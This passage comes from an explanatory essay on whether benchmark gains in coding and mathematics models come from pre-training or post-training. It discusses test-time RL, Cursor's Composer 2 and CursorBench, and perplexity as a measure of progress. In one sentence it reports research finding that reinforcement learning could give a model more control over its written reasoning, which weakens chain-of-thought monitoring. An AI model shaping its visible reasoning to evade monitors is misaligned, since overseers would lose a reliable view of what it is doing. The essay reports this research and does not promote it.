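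*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the same idea to base models and their tuned versions. Each model was trained with reinforcement learning on one solved mathematics problem, then on the test questions without their answers, where it was rewarded for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts. According to the published scores, the tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model were on average 27 points ahead of the base model before this training. Afterward, the gap almost disappeared. The main exception was the version tuned on solutions by DeepSeek-R1, which stayed ahead, consistent with the earlier results on learning from a teacher.

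The result shows that the model could catch up without being given any correct answers beyond the first. It does not show that the untouched base model could reason just as well, because the practice is itself a form of post-training. Models that practised on half of one benchmark did almost as well on the other half, so there was little sign of overfitting to the test questions.

Neither study tested code, but practice of this kind could explain why post-training helped Qwen2.5-Coder-7B so much more on HumanEval+ than on MBPP+. Ahmad and colleagues' experiment with OpenCodeInstruct comes close to the fair comparison that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend. In the developers' own instruct versions, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B led Llama-3.1-8B by 21 points on HumanEval+. The lead was 11 points when both base models were tuned on the same 5 million exercises. Roughly half of Qwen's lead may therefore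 have come from its developers' tuning, and the remaining half is better evidence of what it had learned before tuning.

Equal practice cannot remove every advantage of this kind, because benchmarks also influence pre-training in subtler ways. Ettinger and colleagues chose the proportions of programming languages in Olmo 3's pre-training data partly by how well small trial models did on coding benchmarks, and the mix they chose had more Python and less Java. This prepared the model for tests that are mostly in Python, though most people who use those benchmarks would also call it a better code model.

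### What is known of commercial models

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, says it built its Composer 2 model from Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model with about a trillion weights that anyone can download. Cursor continued the model's pre-training on a large dataset, mostly of code, to improve its knowledge. It then used reinforcement learning on software tasks to make the model better at reasoning and at carrying out long jobs. This division is close to the one in the intermediate view. But what Cursor calls continued pre-training ends with a short phase of supervised tuning on coding tasks, so even here the name of a stage does not reliably describe the training in it.

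Cursor gave three copies of a smaller Qwen coding model different amounts of continued pre-training, then the same brief supervised tuning and the same reinforcement learning. The better a copy predicted the code in Cursor's own repositories before reinforcement learning, the higher its reward afterward. Three copies of one model are limited evidence, but the result suggests that reinforcement learning builds on knowledge from continued pre-training rather than replacing it.

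Cursor also reports that Composer 2 improved over earlier stages of the same reinforcement learning run, both on average and when only the best of several attempts counted. It takes this as evidence that training extended the range of problems the model could solve, contrary to Yue and colleagues' findings. But without results for hundreds of attempts, the model may only have become more reliable on problems it used to solve rarely.

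Composer 2's score of 61.3 per cent on CursorBench illustrates both distortions. Cursor built this benchmark from its engineers' own coding sessions, which keeps the problems out of public training data. A typical task changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in versions of SWE-bench. But Cursor also designed the reinforcement learning to resemble Cursor sessions as closely as possible, with the same tools. This is sensible preparation for the job, but it also trains the model on the test task, so a rival model's lower score could partly reflect unfamiliarity with Cursor. Composer 2.5 follows the same recipe, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, but Cursor has not disclosed the additional data used for its pre-training and fine-tuning.

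The largest developers disclose still less about their stages, though OpenAI has published some research on what each contributes. It measures pre-training by perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if choosing among four equally likely ones. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links lower perplexity in the base model to better reasoning without written steps. It also reports that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could give a model more control over what its written reasoning contains.

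Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a model to predict a very large body of data. This applies the elicitation view to AI as a whole. He also proposes that developers use perplexity to compare their progress.

If he were entirely right, models built on equally good base models would be about equally capable, whenever they were made. Ivanov tested this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using an index that combines many benchmarks to score open-weight reasoning models. At a given base-model perplexity, scores still rose over time at 52 per cent of the rate for the best open-weight reasoning models (margin of error 35 to 75 per cent). The result was much the same whether Ivanov measured perplexity on code or on web text. Something other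 than better prediction therefore accounts for around half of the recent progress in these models. It could be new skills from post-training, better elicitation of old ones or more practice on the kinds of task in the index, but perplexity measurements cannot distinguish between these.
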